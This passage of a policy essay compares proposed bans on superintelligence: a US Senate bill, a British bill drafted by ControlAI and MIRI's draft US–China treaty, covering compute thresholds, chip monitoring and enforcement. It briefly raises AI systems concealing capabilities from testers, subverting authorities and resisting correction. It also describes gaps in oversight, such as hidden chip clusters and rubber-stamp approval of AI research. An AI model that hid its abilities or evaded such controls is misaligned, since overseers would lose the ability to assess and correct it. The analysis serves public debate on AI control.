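Some employees of AI companies back the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors and shares their worries, but it declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

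In November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar proposed something narrower. He posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. This comes closer to addressing an intelligence explosion than anything else American politicians have proposed. But when asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which according to Schlangen mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

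### Britain's bill

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft makes no comparison with human intelligence.

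This definition is the closest to the argument from speed. A system that did irreversible harm before the police or the army could respond would have made them ineffective, whether through speed or cleverness. A very fast system would still be legal if the authorities could stop it. But it is hard to test in advance whether an AI system could defeat an army.

The draft therefore works mostly through three kinds of precursor:

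- **Resources.** The government would have to register the main suppliers of computing power for AI, who would record their customers, how much each one used and, as far as they knew, what for.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to break into computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. They would have to filter training data, for example, and avoid rewarding these skills in training.
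- **Accelerants.** Automated AI research would be a crime in itself.

The last of these includes a rule that AI may do AI research if a person has specified or approved its aims and methods before "each material stage". Research could then go no faster than people could approve it. But a tired researcher who clicks "approve" all day might satisfy the rule. In defining the four skills, the drafters disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but they do not apply that wording to the rule on research. Users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests, so the omission could matter a great deal.

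Individuals could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Good intentions would not be a defence. Courts would also normally order the forbidden model and any copies to be destroyed.

Few bills from individual MPs become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government has said that a ban isn't the "right approach" but that it is considering narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had already asked in the House of Lords in January about plans for an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Sobel has also proposed a "kill switch" power over dangerous AI, though he conceded in a PoliticsHome article that it would have limits.

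### A treaty led by America and China

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid anyone to train a model using more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

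The halt would last until developers could build a superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues want it mainly because they expect that a superintelligence would be misaligned and that people could not recover from the failure. They would not limit how fast an existing model may run, so a company could keep moving today's models to faster chips.

| | Statement | US bill | British bill | MIRI's draft treaty |
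|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence, and any system with a precursor trait | Superintelligence, and automated AI research | Large training runs and some research |
| Trigger | None specified | Performance, listed traits, 10^25 operations for the pause | Power to defeat the authorities, four skills | 10^24 operations, number of chips |
| Lasts | Until scientists agree and the public approves | Permanently; the pause lasts until the department is ready | Indefinitely | Until it is safe, perhaps decades |
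| Penalty | None | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution of companies | Up to life in prison, fines of 10% of turnover or more | Sanctions and stronger measures against countries |
| Speed | No | Only of AI research | No | No |
| Human correction | "Controllably" | Shutdown trait | In the definition, and in approval of research | In the reasons given for it |

### Drawing the line before the system exists

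Developers find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. A law that forbids only a finished capability therefore takes effect after somebody has built a model that has it, which is too late if that model's first serious failure would be irreversible. So drafters use proxies that they can measure earlier or more easily. All of these proxies track capability poorly, and some become less accurate over time.

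Training computation is the most popular proxy because developers know it in advance, but people with similar worries propose thresholds that differ by a factor of 1,000. MIRI's limit is 10^24 operations, the Sanders bill's is 10^25, and Aguirre's was 10^27. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on testing advanced AI applies from 10^26, according to the summary on Congress Docket. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

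A fixed limit on computation also becomes less effective each year. OpenAI used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 for R1, which came out less than two years later and was much better at mathematics and programming. A limit of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 but not R1. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Aguirre cited for image recognition, each tenfold gap between these proposals equals about two and a half years of progress.

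Legislators can allow for this by making limits adjustable. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The British draft would require ministers to review their reasons for the required precautions at least every six months. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will roughly triple between reviews.

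A limit on chips is harder to evade. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps half that in a real training run. At that lower rate, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring starts, and four years to reach the 10^24 limit. The rule would inconvenience universities and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence. It could also miss a project that linked a hundred hidden groups of 16 chips. In theory, such a project could reach the 10^24 limit in two weeks, though slow connections between the sites would make it take longer.

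A ban based on a list of traits comes closest to targeting the actual danger, but it is the hardest kind to write. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive humans could cover a poker program that bluffs. The British draft lists the ability to acquire financial resources autonomously, and it counts deliberately improving a listed skill as helping to develop a superintelligence, so it might cover a bank that improved a self-learning trading program. Security companies train AI to break into their clients' networks so that the clients can repair the weaknesses, and criminals need the same skill. A list of traits can also miss dangerous systems, because testers may fail to bring out a model's ability or the model may conceal it.

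In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti, argues that trying to ban superintelligence is misconceived, and has the subtitle "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." The laser ban is evidence against that claim, but the governments that agreed to it knew what such a laser was and could recognise one, which is much harder with a superintelligence.

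### Finding chips, watching them and limiting research

Scher and colleagues think a ban is enforceable because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from very few suppliers. The coalition would first have to find the chips that already exist by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track, since inspectors could follow them from the factory.

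This works better for large projects than for small ones. To reach 10^27 operations in a year, a developer would need about 63,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 44 megawatts for the chips alone. That would be difficult to hide from a hostile intelligence service. Reaching 10^24 in a year would take only 64 chips drawing about 45 kilowatts, which a small workshop might use. Inspectors would probably miss some violations of that size, though a single model trained at that scale today would not be a superintelligence.

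The coalition would next check what the chips in monitored sites are doing. It would permit inference (running existing models) but restrict the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually distinguish the two. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access, which might expose commercial or military secrets. Training and inference are also getting harder to distinguish, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successes, and most of that computation is inference.

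How long chip controls would work depends on whether research is also limited. Suppose building a dangerous system would take 10^27 operations today and the requirement keeps falling by a factor of 2.5 a year. After ten years it would take about 10^23, which a legal, unmonitored group of 16 chips could do in five months. Chip controls alone would therefore work only for a limited time. If the ban on research also worked, the requirement would fall much more slowly and the controls would last much longer.

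Research is far harder to police than chips, because an improvement to a training algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics that one person can test on a handful of chips. Scher and colleagues want to draw on experience with nuclear and chemical weapons, which is mixed. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and gave up when another publication printed similar information. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for nearly two decades. A ban could slow progress a great deal by stopping companies from hiring thousands of people to look for better algorithms, but it would not stop everyone.

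When inspectors find a violation inside a member country, its courts can punish the people responsible and order the model destroyed. This has to happen quickly, because anyone with access to the model can copy it in minutes. For countries that don't join, the draft mentions economic sanctions and "sufficiently" suppressing their AI development. Suppression could mean cutting off their chip supply, sabotage or, ultimately, force. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a threat is credible against a small country, but making it against a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous.

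Despite these weaknesses, enforcing a ban has the advantage of allowing more time than correcting a superintelligence would. Human organisations need months to buy chips and train a model, so detecting a violation, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting could all take weeks and still be in time. That advantage would shrink if AI took over more of the research.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the plan's drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, openings for authoritarian governments, the end of America's lead, and heavy costs to industry and financial markets. They also accept that there is no political will for it.

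### If rivals carry on

The most common objection to a ban is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

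MIRI's researchers largely agree with them about a pause by one country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

Advocates of a ban reply that nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can correct. If premises 1 to 4 are true, an American superintelligence would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. This is a strong answer to anyone who accepts those premises, but in the long stretch before superintelligence, more capable AI gives military and economic advantages to whoever has it. A government that thinks its own engineers could keep control also has a strong reason to continue, whatever its rivals believe.

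The other reply is that rivals can make agreements. Sanders pointed to Ronald Reagan, who "had to sit down with Gorbachev" to negotiate on nuclear weapons, and his bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and use export controls in the meantime. The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles. Inspectors watched both sides destroy more than 2,600 of them, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. Enemies can therefore verify a ban on something valuable, but a ban on AI would be harder to verify because software can be copied over the internet, while missiles are large objects that inspectors can count.

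The negotiations for that treaty began in 1981 and took six years. The Sanders bill would pause American development at once, so if talks with China took about as long, America's six-month lead would run out well before they ended. The rivalry objection is therefore strong against that pause but much weaker against MIRI's plan, which would bind both countries from the start.

Some politicians and campaigners want to start with agreements that stop short of banning superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the race. Both proposals would require the two governments to let inspectors into each other's data centres, and a ban could not work without such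 inspections.
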